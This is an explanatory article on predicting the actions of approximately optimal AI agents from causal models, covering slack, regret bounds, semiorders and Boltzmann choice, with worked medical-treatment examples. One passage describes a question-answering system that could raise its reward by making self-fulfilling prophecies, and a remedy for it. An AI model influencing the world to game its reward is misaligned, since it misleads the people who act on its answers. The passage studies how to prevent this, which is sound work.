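# Predicting the actions of AI agents that choose only approximately optimally

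## What it takes to predict an action from a causal model

One way to predict what an agent will do is to work out which action would best serve its goals. The observer writes down how each available action would change the world, values each outcome according to what the agent wants, and computes which action ranks highest. This method is useful for AI agents, which are software systems that choose actions in pursuit of an objective, because it can be applied to situations in which nobody has yet watched the system act. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) formalizes the method for an agent whose inner workings the observer cannot see.

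The basic method assumes that the agent takes the best action. An agent with limited time and computing power may settle for one that is nearly best, and then more than one action remains possible. How precise the prediction can be then depends on how much the actions differ in value and how large a loss the agent will accept.

### A treatment decision as a causal model

The following example simplifies a medical case from Bellot and colleagues and uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An AI system gives each patient one of two treatments, d1 or d0. The outcome Y is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails. Success depends partly on blood pressure, Z, which is 1 for normal pressure and 0 for high pressure. When Z = 1, d1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and d0 with probability 0.2. When Z = 0, d1 succeeds with probability 0.3 and d0 with probability 0.6. The observer has watched the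 agent in an environment where Z = 1 with probability q.

*Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Expected utility* (EU) is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. With utilities of 1 and 0 it equals the chance of success:

EU(d1) = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q)

EU(d0) = 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q)

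Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives the *preference gap*, Δ = q − 0.3. At q = 0.4, the expected utility is 0.54 for d1 and 0.44 for d0, so d1 leads by 0.10, or ten extra successes per hundred patients. If q falls below 0.3, d0 becomes the better treatment.

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations for how each variable arises from other variables and from unobserved factors. Two equations suffice here, besides the agent's choice of d:

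- Z = 1 if U₁ < q, and 0 otherwise
- Y = 1 if U₂ < p(d, Z), and 0 otherwise

U₁ and U₂ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that represent everything about the patient that nobody records. The function p(d, Z) returns the success rates above.

The equations become useful when something changes. Suppose every patient also takes a second drug that forces blood pressure to normal. This is an *intervention*, which the analyst models by replacing the equation for Z with the constant Z = 1 and leaving the equation for Y alone. The expected utilities become 0.9 and 0.2, and the gap between them widens from 0.10 to 0.70.

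That last step assumed that U₁ and U₂ are independent. If general fitness, for example, affects both blood pressure and recovery, then patients whose blood pressure is naturally normal differ from those who reach normal pressure with a drug, and the rates 0.9 and 0.2 may not apply to the second group. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on every frequency in the data but differ on which treatment is better once Z is forced to 1. An observer can therefore often determine only a range of possible gaps, and the formal test for ruling out an action uses the lowest gap in that range.

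### The three premises

A prediction of this kind rests on three premises:

1. **A world model.** The agent acts as if some particular structural causal model gave the effects of its actions.
2. **A utility.** The agent values the possible outcomes in some particular way.
3. **A rule of choice.** Some rule leads from the world model and the utility to an action. An *exact maximiser* always takes an action with the highest expected utility under its world model.

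The world model describes the agent's behaviour, not how the agent works inside. An agent can maximise expected utility without calculating it. A textbook chapter, *Bounded Rationality*, gives an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a person can catch a ball without computing its path by moving so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range.

The prediction depends heavily on the agent's rule of choice, which is easy to overlook. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon listed similar ingredients (available actions, outcomes, pay-offs, probabilities) and then described several rules. Under his max-min rule, an agent assumes that the worst possible outcome will follow whatever it does, and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Either treatment can fail, so the worst outcome is 0 for both, and an agent following this rule has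 no reason to prefer d1 even if d1 works with probability 0.9 and the other treatment with probability 0.2. We therefore can't predict which treatment it will choose, whereas we can predict that an expected-utility maximiser with the same world model and utility will choose d1.

Now loosen the rule. Suppose the agent takes some action whose expected utility lies within λ of the best. The quantity λ is the agent's *slack*: the largest shortfall in expected utility, judged by the agent's own world model, at which it may still choose an action. The *remaining actions*, those the observer cannot rule out, are then all actions a for which

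EU(a) ≥ EU(best) − λ

When λ = 0, this is exact maximisation. Suppose every patient is still on the blood-pressure drug and there is a third treatment, d2, with a success rate of 0.85. An exact maximiser takes d1. At λ = 0.1 the system might take d1 or d2, and d0 becomes possible again only when λ reaches 0.7. The prediction at λ = 0.1 is therefore still enough for a hospital that only worries the system might prescribe d0, but not for a pharmacist who has to know which drug to stock. The rule doesn't give probabilities for d1 and d2.

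Bellot and colleagues make the same change in their framework. For an exact maximiser, they rule out an action if some alternative beats it under every world model that fits the data. For what they call a "bounded" agent, the alternative must beat it by more than λ under every such model.

### Three reasons for an apparently poor choice

In the earlier environment without the second drug, where q = 0.4, the designers want successful treatments and the agent prescribes d0. An agent's *regret* is the best attainable expected utility minus the expected utility of what the agent does. Measured by success in the true environment, the regret here is 0.10. That figure depends on the utility function and environment used to calculate it, and at least three quite different agents could have made this choice.

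One agent has a wrong world model. It has the success rates right but puts the probability of normal blood pressure at 0.2 instead of 0.4. Under that model d0 is the better treatment, and the agent correctly chooses it. Another agent knows every probability but has a different goal from the designers'. It deducts 0.20 from the utility of d1 because the drug is expensive, and it also chooses the best action for its goal. The last agent has the right model and the designers' goal but still takes the action that is worse given that model and goal.

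| Why the agent takes d0 | EU(d1), by its own model and goal | EU(d0), by its own model and goal | Regret by its own model and goal | Regret by success in the true environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong world model | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Different goal | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Failure to maximise | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only the agent that fails to maximise needs any slack to explain its choice. Its λ must be at least 0.10, but a single prescription of d0 does not put an upper limit on it.

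The observed action is the same in all three cases, so the observer needs other evidence to tell them apart. Correct figures on blood pressure would lead the misinformed agent to choose d1, and a free supply of d1 would do the same for the cost-conscious agent. Neither change would give the agent with slack a new reason to switch, since it already has the correct figures and isn't deterred by cost.

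Confusing the causes leads to wrong predictions. Suppose an observer takes the cost-conscious agent for one with slack of exactly 0.10 and predicts its behaviour in a population where q is 0.45. The success rates there differ by 0.15, more than the slack, so the observer rules out d0. But after the deduction for cost, d1 is worth 0.37 to the agent and d0 is worth 0.42, so the agent prescribes d0 again.

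Bellot and colleagues separate the causes by relaxing one assumption at a time. They start with a *grounded* agent, whose world model gives the true effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watched it. They then allow errors in the world model, choices that are only approximately optimal, and a proxy goal. For example, a medical AI might pursue its own notion of disease progression instead of the biomarker its designers intended.

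*Bounded Rationality* describes cases in which people fail by their own standards. In one, someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and gives you ten seconds. You want the money, you are able to say "181 and 457", and arithmetic you already accept implies that this answer is correct, but you almost certainly fail to get the money. In the chapter's more ordinary cases, a shopper forgets the soap, and a walker follows the highway because the nicer route through the park never comes to mind.

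These cases suggest that slack is not always a small tolerance. The person who cannot factor the number loses the whole £100, and an overlooked option may be better than the chosen one by any amount. An observer who sets λ to allow only for near-ties will miss such failures. Slack also does not imply bad design, since an agent may run the best program that its hardware and time allow (*bounded optimality*) and still not choose the best action.

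### Satisficing and imperfect discrimination

The idea that agents settle for less than the best long predates its use for AI. In 1955, Simon argued that there was no evidence that people, in choices of any complexity, perform the computations that classical theory requires. He proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones at an *aspiration level*. For example, a person selling a house might set an acceptable price of $15,000 and take the first offer above it. In 1956, he called this way of choosing *satisficing*. It can greatly reduce the work of choosing. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but in two positions he tried, searching for a good-enough move meant examining fewer than 100.

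Simon also wrote that when several moves lead to a forced mate, it is "very hard to predict which alternative would be chosen", because no theory gives the order in which the player examines them. The house sale is easier to predict, since offers arrive one at a time and the seller takes the first that meets the aspiration level. Knowing the order can thus allow a definite prediction even when several actions meet that level. Simon suggested that the aspiration level itself rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, which would tend to leave few satisfactory options at any one time.

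The idea of slack as a margin between two options has a different origin. *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* (Jamison and Lau, 1973) points out that standard economic theory gives people virtually perfect powers of discrimination, so that any difference in utility, however slight, settles the choice. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption. He borrowed the "just noticeable difference" from psychophysics, the study of how sensation varies with physical stimuli, and applied it to utility. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved a theorem that connects Luce's work to slack. As Suzuki (2010) states it in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, preferences over a finite set of options have Luce's structure, a *semiorder*, exactly when one can assign utilities u and a fixed positive threshold δ such that the agent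 prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Bellot and colleagues take their interpretation of λ from the economist Paweł Dziewulski. In *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (2022), Dziewulski lets the threshold vary from option to option and keeps the agent's choices separate from its true utility. He shows that even when choices are too inconsistent for exact maximisation, an observer can still learn about the underlying utility and make predictions about new choices, if they draw conclusions only from clear-cut comparisons. If the agent takes x when something objectively better than y was available, that is evidence that x is better than y. But if it takes x when y itself was available, the two may have been too close to tell apart.

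When an agent notices only differences above some threshold, its indifference need not be transitive. Ordinary indifference is transitive, so if x is exactly as good as y, and y is exactly as good as z, then x is as good as z. With a threshold, the agent may notice no difference between x and y or between y and z, yet still prefer x to z. Luce's example, which Suzuki quotes, is a row of 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and the last with five, each slightly sweeter than the one before. A drinker who prefers one cube to five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but will prefer the first cup to the last.

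Suppose treatments x, y and z have expected utilities of 0.90, 0.83 and 0.76, and the agent may choose any treatment whose expected utility is within 0.10 (the slack) of the best available. The utilities of y and z differ by 0.07, so if only those two are available, the agent may choose either. The same is true of x and y. But x and z differ by 0.14, so the agent will not choose z when x is available. Adding x to y and z therefore lets an observer rule out z but not y, although nothing about y or z has changed. The observer has to compare each action with the best one available, and repeat the comparison whenever the available actions change.

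## Testing whether an action can be ruled out

The comparisons so far took the agent's expected utilities as given. An observer may instead have only a record of what the agent did and what happened afterwards. That record is enough to compute the preference gap as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, many different gaps may fit the record, so the test that Bellot and colleagues propose has to allow for all of them.

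### What the observer must know

The observer knows, for each action d, how often each combination of values of the recorded variables occurs when the agent takes d. P_d denotes these frequencies. In the treatment example, P_d1(Z = 1, Y = 1) is the share of all patients on d1 who have normal blood pressure and recover. At q = 0.4, it is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The record has to cover every action. An agent that has always prescribed d1 leaves no evidence about d0, so Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent takes each action at least some of the time, as it might while exploring. The observer also has to record everything the agent bases its choices on. Suppose the agent reads doctors' notes the observer never sees, and gives d1 to the patients who seem strongest from those notes. The raw success rate of d1 will then overstate how well the treatment works.

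The observer also has to know the agent's utility. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, notes that the same actions can come from many combinations of world model and goal. Bellot and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by treating the utility as one of the recorded variables, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The record is connected to the agent by the assumption that the agent is grounded, meaning that its world model gives exactly the frequencies P_d for every action. Grounding does not determine what the agent expects to happen if somebody else changes a patient's blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for an agent that learned by trial and error in that same environment.

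To test whether an action a can be ruled out, the observer compares it with an alternative b. The preference gap Δ(b over a) is EU(b) − EU(a) under one world model, computed in the shifted environment given whatever the agent sees before it chooses (its *context*, c). The observer finds the smallest value of Δ(b over a) across all the structural causal models that a grounded agent could have. If that value is above zero, an exact maximiser will not take a.

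The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. With two treatments, the two conditions are equivalent.

### Two world models that fit the same data

Bellot and colleagues' two models for their medical case use different numbers from the running example. Patients come in five equally common types, and the type stands for everything unrecorded about a patient, such as fitness or attitude to health. Without a second drug, types 1 and 4 have Z = 1 and the others have Z = 0. The observer sees each patient's Z and outcome but not the type. The agent will then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1.

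The table gives the outcome for each type (1 for success) under the two models, called A and B here.

| Patient type | Z without the drug | d1, no drug (A and B) | d0, no drug (A and B) | d1, Z fixed at 1, model A | d0, Z fixed at 1, model A | d1, Z fixed at 1, model B | d0, Z fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
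| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Without the drug, the models agree on every patient, and d1 is better by 0.2. Once the drug fixes Z at 1, d1 is better by 0.6 under model A and d0 is better by 0.4 under model B. The observer cannot tell which model describes the agent.

The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed with Z = 1. Types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so the drug changes nothing for them and their recorded outcomes still hold. Under model B, a type 2 patient who recovered on d1 before the drug no longer does afterwards, and recovers on d0 instead. The data don't rule this out, though a doctor might find it strange.

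The same reasoning gives the worst case for any claim about the gap. d1's lead over d0 is smallest when d1 fails for every patient of types 2, 3 and 5, who make up 60% of patients, and d0 succeeds for all of them. The success rate of d1 is then 0.4, from types 1 and 4, and the success rate of d0 is 0.8, with 0.2 from type 4 and 0.6 from types 2, 3 and 5. The gap is −0.4, the same as under model B.

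The smallest lead of d0 over d1 is −0.8. It occurs under the reverse assumption, where d0 succeeds only for type 4, a rate of 0.2, and d1 succeeds for everyone, a rate of 1. The gap in Model A is not quite that low, because d1 still fails for type 2. Both minimum gaps are below zero, so an observer can rule out neither treatment.

In symbols, the smallest lead of d1 over d0 is

P_d1(Z = 1, Y = 1) − [P_d0(Z = 1, Y = 1) + 1 − P(Z = 1)]

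where the 1 − P(Z = 1) in the bracket is the unseen 60%, all credited to d0. Patients with Z = 1 either recover or fail on d0, so the expression simplifies to

P_d1(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P_d0(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

and swapping the treatments gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. With no data at all the minimum would be −1, so the record does narrow the range, though not by enough.

### The general condition

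Theorem 1 in the paper extends this calculation to any utility between 0 and 1, to interventions on several variables at once, and to agents that see some context c before choosing. The shift fixes the variables Z at the values z. A grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of actions a and b, L(b) − H(a) > 0, where

L(b) = E_b[Y | c, z] · P_b(c, z) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z))

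H(a) = (E_a[Y | c, z] · P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z))

L(b) is the lowest expected utility that b could have after the shift, and H(a) is the highest that a could have. They contain the following quantities:

- E_b[Y | c, z] is the average recorded utility of b in cases where the context was c and Z already had the value z. P_b(c, z) is the share of such cases, so the product of the two is the utility that the observer can count on.
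- 1 − P_b(z) is the share of cases in which Z had some other value. The intervention will move all of these to z, and the record does not show what will happen to them.
- In L(b), the unseen cases appear only below the line, so they count as cases with a utility of 0. In H(a) the corresponding share, 1 − P_a(z), also appears above the line, so those cases have a utility of 1.

If the agent sees no context, P_b(c, z) is just P_b(z) and both denominators equal 1. If the utility is also binary, then E_b[Y | z] · P_b(z) is P_b(z, Y = 1), and H(a) becomes 1 − P_a(z, Y = 0). The lower bound on the gap is therefore

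P_b(z, Y = 1) + P_a(z, Y = 0) − 1

We can rule out a only if the share of patients who already had Z = z and recovered on b, plus the share who already had Z = z and failed on a, is more than 1.

In the running example, d0 is the action to exclude and the second drug fixes Z at 1, so the shares are 0.9q and 0.8q. The bound is 1.7q − 1, which is 0.53 at q = 0.9, 0.02 at q = 0.6 and −0.32 at q = 0.4. An exact maximiser will therefore avoid d0 in the first two environments, but the observer can't exclude d0 at q = 0.4.

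The gap of exactly 0.70 found earlier for this intervention depended on the assumption that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Bellot and colleagues do not make that assumption, so they get a range of possible gaps instead of a single value. The lower bound, d1's guaranteed lead, can be written as 0.7 − 1.7(1 − q), so it falls by 0.017 for each percentage point of patients who did not already have normal blood pressure. The largest possible gap is 1 − 0.3q. The range therefore has a width of 2(1 − q), running from 0.53 to 0.73 at q = 0.9 and from 0.02 to 0.82 at q = 0.6.

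Because Theorem 1 is an "if and only if" result, no other analysis of the same data can rule out more actions. Whenever the inequality fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct a world model that fits the record and under which a is at least as good as b. Ruling out a would then require more data or further assumptions. For example, they show that the bounds become strictly tighter if hidden factors do not link Z to the outcome within groups of patients defined by some recorded variable.

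Context can weaken the test in a surprising way. Suppose the agent at q = 0.6 also sees a laboratory result that is positive for half the patients, whatever their blood pressure, and that makes no difference to either success rate. For patients with a positive result, P(c, z) is 0.3 and the unseen share is 0.4, so

L(d1) − H(d0) = 0.27/0.70 − 0.46/0.70 ≈ −0.27

and the observer can no longer exclude d0. The reason is that the second drug might also change the laboratory result, in which case all of the unseen 40% could turn up with a positive one. If the context were the patient's age, that would be absurd, since no drug changes anyone's age. An observer who adds this knowledge recovers the bound of 0.02.

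### Several environments and unknown shifts

Observing the agent in more than one place can help when too few cases in one place match the conditions after the shift. Suppose the shift will fix two variables, giving every patient normal blood pressure (Z = 1) and making every patient fast (W = 1). In the ordinary hospital, half the patients meet both conditions, with the usual success rates of 0.9 and 0.2, so the bound is 1.7 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.15. The observer then watches the same agent on a ward where everybody fasts. There, 80% of patients have normal blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. Only the other 20% of cases are now unseen, and the bound rises to 1.7 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.36.

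In the general case, covered by Theorem 2, the observer may take the evidence for b from one environment and the evidence against a from another, and uses whichever pair gives the highest bound. Bellot and colleagues prove that an environment with some of the relevant variables already fixed never gives a worse bound than the original one. They also prove that the combined bound cannot be improved when two environments together fix everything the shift will fix. The agent has to be grounded in each environment. If its world model is wrong about the fasting ward, the observer's data from that ward do not constrain it.

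An observer who can run many interventions may also recover much of the agent's world model. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that are told which intervention is in force and whose regret is at most δ under each of a wide family of interventions. Regret here is measured against the best policy in the true environment after the intervention. An observer can use such an agent's choices to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility, and for small δ the model's error grows in proportion to δ.

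The method is to find the point where the agent switches actions. In the running example, suppose an observer varies the share of patients with normal blood pressure and tells the agent the new share each time. An exact maximiser switches from d0 to d1 at q = 0.3, where the treatments are equally good. An agent with a slack of 0.05 might switch anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35, so the observer can infer less precisely what its world model is.

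At the other extreme, the agent may learn that something about blood pressure is different in a new hospital, without learning what. By Theorem 3, an observer then can't rule out any action, whatever the data. For example, the agent might expect every patient's blood pressure to be the opposite of what it would have been. The data don't include any patient's outcome at the opposite pressure, so they are consistent with a world model in which d1 fails and d0 succeeds for every patient, which gives a gap of −1, and also with one in which the reverse happens, which gives a gap of +1.

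Partial knowledge of the shift helps somewhat. Bellot and colleagues consider deploying their medical AI in an older population in which Z = 1 for 90% of patients instead of 40%. The agent knows this figure but not its cause. For patients with Z = 1, the lower bound on d1's lead over d0 is −0.55, compared with −0.4 when a drug fixes Z at 1 for everyone. The bound on d0's lead stays at −1. Their condition for this kind of shift is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that fails it may still be predictable.

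### Adding slack

All of these conditions assume an exact maximiser. For an agent with slack, Bellot and colleagues use equation 15, under which the observer can exclude a only if there is an alternative b for which

smallest Δ(b over a) across all valid world models > λ

Corollary 2 applies this to Theorem 1. The left-hand side is unchanged, and the condition becomes L(b) − H(a) > λ. According to the paper, the same replacement works for its other results. It makes no difference to Theorem 3, where the bound is already −1.

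Bellot and colleagues explain λ as imperfect discrimination. Like Luce's coffee drinker, the agent can tell two alternatives apart only if they differ by enough. Other agents might choose a slightly worse action because they see the difference but don't care about it, or because they stop searching once they have found something nearly as good. Corollary 2 holds for all of these agents because it assumes only that the agent never takes an action more than λ worse than an available alternative. Defining slack as a percentage of the best utility, or as a probability of error, would require a different test.

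In the running example the condition is 1.7q − 1 > λ, so q must exceed (1 + λ)/1.7. The table compares this with the original environment, where nobody takes the second drug and the gap is known to be q − 0.3.

| Slack λ | q needed to exclude d0, no second drug | q needed to exclude d0, second drug fixes Z at 1 | Is d0 excluded with the drug at q = 0.9 (bound 0.53)? | Is d0 excluded with the drug at q = 0.6 (bound 0.02)? |
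|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.30 | above 0.588 | yes | yes |
| 0.05 | above 0.35 | above 0.618 | yes | no |
| 0.1 | above 0.40 | above 0.647 | yes | no |

At q = 0.6 the prediction holds for an exact maximiser but fails for an agent that tolerates a loss of five successes per hundred patients. At q = 0.9 it holds for any slack λ below 0.53. The observer only needs to know that λ is smaller than the bound, so the size of the bound is worth reporting as well as its sign.

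Slack and ignorance of the world model use up the same margin. With the second drug, d0 is excluded when

0.7 − 1.7(1 − q) − λ > 0

so a slack of 0.05 costs the observer as much as a fall of about three percentage points in q. At q = 0.6 nearly all of the margin has gone before slack comes in: 0.68 of the 0.70 is lost because the observer does not know how the remaining 40% of patients would respond. A better record would help more there than a more exact agent. With a slack of 0.7 or more, no value of q is high enough.

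Sampling error also reduces the usable margin, since the theorems assume that the frequencies P_d are known exactly. With 1,000 patients on each treatment at q = 0.6, the estimated bound has a standard error of about 0.022, which is larger than the bound, so this is too little data to rely on the prediction even for an exact maximiser. At q = 0.9 the standard error is about 0.019, which is small compared with the bound of 0.53.

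### Three or more actions

With more treatments to choose from, ruling out one bad action is often much easier than identifying the one the agent will take. Suppose the agent can again choose d2, which succeeds with probability 0.85 when blood pressure is normal. For an exact maximiser, the observer can still exclude d0 once q is above 0.588, by comparing it with d1. But to predict that the agent will choose d1, the observer also has to exclude d2. The lower bound on d1's lead over d2 is 0.9q + 0.15q − 1, which is above zero only if q exceeds 0.952. Even at q = 1 the bound is only 0.05, so an agent with a slack of 0.05 is never strongly predictable here.

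Bellot and colleagues define an action as excluded if it is not optimal under any valid world model, but their test requires a single alternative that beats it under every valid model. These conditions are equivalent when there are only two actions, but with three, an action can satisfy the definition and still fail the test.

A clinic treats infections that are either bacterial or viral. An antibiotic succeeds with probability 0.9 against bacterial infections and 0.1 against viral ones, and an antiviral has the reverse rates. Bed rest succeeds with probability 0.4 in both cases. The observer knows that the agent has these rates right, but doesn't know what share p of infections the agent expects to be bacterial in a new town. The expected utilities are 0.1 + 0.8p for the antibiotic and 0.9 − 0.8p for the antiviral. At least one of them is 0.5 or more for any p, so an exact maximiser will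 never prescribe bed rest. But neither drug beats bed rest under every world model, because the antibiotic is worse at p = 0 and the antiviral is worse at p = 1. A test that compares bed rest with one alternative at a time would therefore wrongly fail to rule it out.

The observer can safely test any action by finding the best alternative's lead over it under each world model and taking the smallest of these leads. For bed rest, the smallest lead is 0.1, at p = 0.5, so the observer can rule out bed rest for any agent with a slack below 0.1.

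In the setting of Theorem 1, the shortcut rules out every action that can be ruled out. To show that their bound cannot be improved, Bellot and colleagues use a world model in which a succeeds in all the unseen cases and b fails in all of them. The observer knows nothing about those cases, so every other alternative can fail in them too, which gives all the alternatives their smallest possible leads over a in the same model. If none of these leads exceeds λ, the agent may take a under that model, so the observer cannot rule it out. The clinic is different because the observer knows success rates that link the two drugs, and no single value of p makes both of them bad.

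### Predictions from the causal graph alone

Sometimes an observer knows which variables affect which others but doesn't know any of the probabilities. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, work out what can be predicted from this knowledge alone. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph whose arrows represent causal effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. Arrows into the decision node represent what the agent sees before it chooses.

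In one example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone.

An agent has an *observation incentive* for a variable if seeing it before the decision would strictly raise the best attainable expected utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph permits such an incentive exactly when, given the decision and everything else the agent sees, the variable still carries information about a utility that the decision can influence. The step count meets this condition because it reflects physical activity, but the distance estimate does not, since it adds no information once the step count is known. Physical activity itself also meets the condition, so one should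 expect the system to try to infer it.

They similarly define an agent as having an *intervention incentive* on a variable if being able to control it would raise the agent's best attainable expected utility. To find these incentives, the observer deletes the arrows from useless observations into the decision, then looks for a directed path from the variable to the utility. Better tracker firmware would help because it would make the step count more accurate. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, but getting them dirty some other way would not help.

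The method can reveal unwanted incentives before anyone has built the system. Everitt and colleagues apply it to a question-answering system that receives a reward when its answer proves correct. People read the answers and act on them, so there is a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The system could therefore increase its reward by making a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as predicting a bankruptcy that the prediction itself then causes. One remedy they discuss is to decide at random whether people read the answer. If they read it, the reward is fixed at zero, and if nobody reads it, the system is scored on its accuracy. The system cannot raise its reward by influencing the world in either case.

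Everitt and colleagues list the assumption of perfect rationality among the limitations of their work and call it "almost always unrealistic". They defend it by arguing that agents approach rational behaviour as they become more intelligent, so rational behaviour indicates what an agent is striving towards. Levine criticises the utility-maximising picture more generally, because it requires exact calculations over an exponentially large number of possible futures.

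Slack affects these predictions because an incentive exists whenever a variable has positive value, however small, and an agent with slack may forgo a small gain. Suppose the treatment agent has to request a blood-pressure reading before it can see Z, and nobody takes the second drug. With the reading, it can give d1 when Z = 1 and d0 when Z = 0, for an expected utility of 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q). Without it, and with q above 0.3, the agent does best by always giving d1. The reading therefore adds 0.3(1 − q) to expected utility, which is 0.18 at q = 0.4 and 0.03 at q = 0.9. The graph is the same at both values of q and permits an observation incentive for Z, but an agent with a slack of 0.05 will request the reading at q = 0.4 and may not at q = 0.9.

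An agent with slack might also let its choice depend on a useless observation, which an exact maximiser has no reason to do. For example, the agent might use the distance estimate to choose between two nearly equal calorie recommendations. The graph still correctly shows that the observation is worthless to the agent, but this no longer implies that the agent will ignore it.

The actions that a given slack allows also depend on when the agent gets the information. If the reading at q = 0.9 is already on the screen, equation 15 applies to each patient separately. For a patient with high blood pressure, d0 succeeds with probability 0.6 and d1 with probability 0.3. The difference of 0.3 is well above the slack of 0.05, so the observer can rule out d1 for this patient, even though an agent that never requested the reading could have given d1.

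## Choosing a definition of approximately optimal

Corollary 2 assumes that an agent never takes an action more than λ worse than the best one available. An observer may have other evidence that an agent chooses well, such as a developer's measurement of its average loss. An agent with a low average loss can still make an occasional bad choice, so a limit of 0.05 on average loss supports different predictions from a limit of 0.05 on the loss from every action.

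Most of the examples below again use the patients who all take the second drug, which fixes Z at 1. In the agent's world model, d1 leads d0 by at least 0.53 if q = 0.9 and by at least 0.02 if q = 0.6.

### A limit on every choice

Corollary 2 uses the *threshold* definition, which limits the loss from each choice. With λ = 0.05 and q = 0.6, the agent might prescribe d0 to one patient in a hundred or to every patient, because the definition doesn't assign probabilities to the actions it allows.

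This definition fits agents that cannot tell nearly equal options apart. It also fits some scheduling and routing software, which stops searching once it has proved that its current plan is within a set distance of the best. It doesn't fit an agent that sometimes overlooks an option.

Dziewulski prefers a sharp threshold partly because a single choice outside it is enough to refute it. In psychophysics, the just-noticeable difference is statistical, because people detect a difference of a given size only some of the time. He argues that researchers could not refute a statistical threshold with only a few recorded choices per person.

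### A limit on the average loss

Some agents choose partly at random. Such an agent has a *policy*, which gives each action a a probability P(a). The policy's expected regret is its average shortfall, here judged by the agent's own world model:

expected regret = Σ P(a) · [EU(best) − EU(a)]

Suppose the observer knows only that this sum is at most λ. None of its terms can be negative, so no single term can exceed λ. For an action that falls short of the best by Δ, this means P(a) · Δ ≤ λ, and therefore

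P(a) ≤ λ/Δ

With λ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.53, the limit is 0.094, so the agent may prescribe d0 up to about 9% of the time. If the true gap is larger than 0.53, the limit is lower. The expected regret alone can't give a tighter limit, because an agent that prescribes d0 with probability λ/Δ, and d1 otherwise, has an expected regret of exactly λ. When Δ is smaller than λ, the limit is above 1, so it is useless. For example, at q = 0.6 the agent might prescribe d0 to everyone and lose only 0.02 per patient.

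With three or more actions, the regret from every mistake counts toward the same limit. Suppose the success rates are known to be 0.9 for d1, 0.85 for d2 and 0.2 for d0. An agent with an expected regret of at most 0.05 could prescribe d2 to every patient, or d0 to 7% of them, but not both. Giving d0 to 4% of patients adds 0.028 to its expected regret, and the remaining 0.022 lets it give d2 to at most 44%.

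This definition suits agents that experiment. An agent might prescribe d1 in 95% of cases and pick d1 or d0 at random in the rest, so that it prescribes d0 to one patient in forty. If d1 leads by 0.70, the agent's expected regret is 0.025 × 0.70 = 0.0175, but a threshold that covers all its choices would have to be 0.70. An observer who used 0.0175 in Corollary 2 would wrongly conclude that this agent never prescribes d0.

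Converting an expected regret into a threshold safely requires accepting some chance of error. By the same reasoning as before, an agent with an expected regret of at most λ has at most probability p of taking an action more than λ/p worse than the best one. For λ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the agent's choice is within 0.5 of the best at least 90% of the time.

Whether a 9% chance is tolerable depends on the harm and on how often the agent chooses. A pharmacist can allow for it by stocking a few extra packets of d0. But if the agent chooses independently at random for each patient, the chance that at least one of twenty patients receives d0 could be as high as 86%. An average taken over many different situations lets the agent stray even further from optimal in one of them, since its whole loss could be concentrated there.

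### Choice probabilities that depend on utility

Under *Boltzmann choice*, the agent takes each action with a probability that rises with its expected utility u(a):

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / S, where S = Σ exp(βu(b)) over all available actions b

The parameter β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows its choices come closer to exact maximisation. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), which presents a framework for inferring how somebody makes decisions from what they do, describes this as the usual way to model a decision policy. One advantage is that it gives a single distribution over behaviour, whereas a threshold gives only a set of permitted actions.

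Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels S, so the odds of the better action against the worse one are exp(βΔ). At β = 10 and Δ = 0.53, the odds in favour of d1 are exp(5.3), or about 200 to 1, so the agent prescribes d0 to 0.5% of patients. With the same β and Δ = 0.02, the odds are exp(0.2), or 1.22 to 1, so the agent prescribes d0 to 45% of patients.

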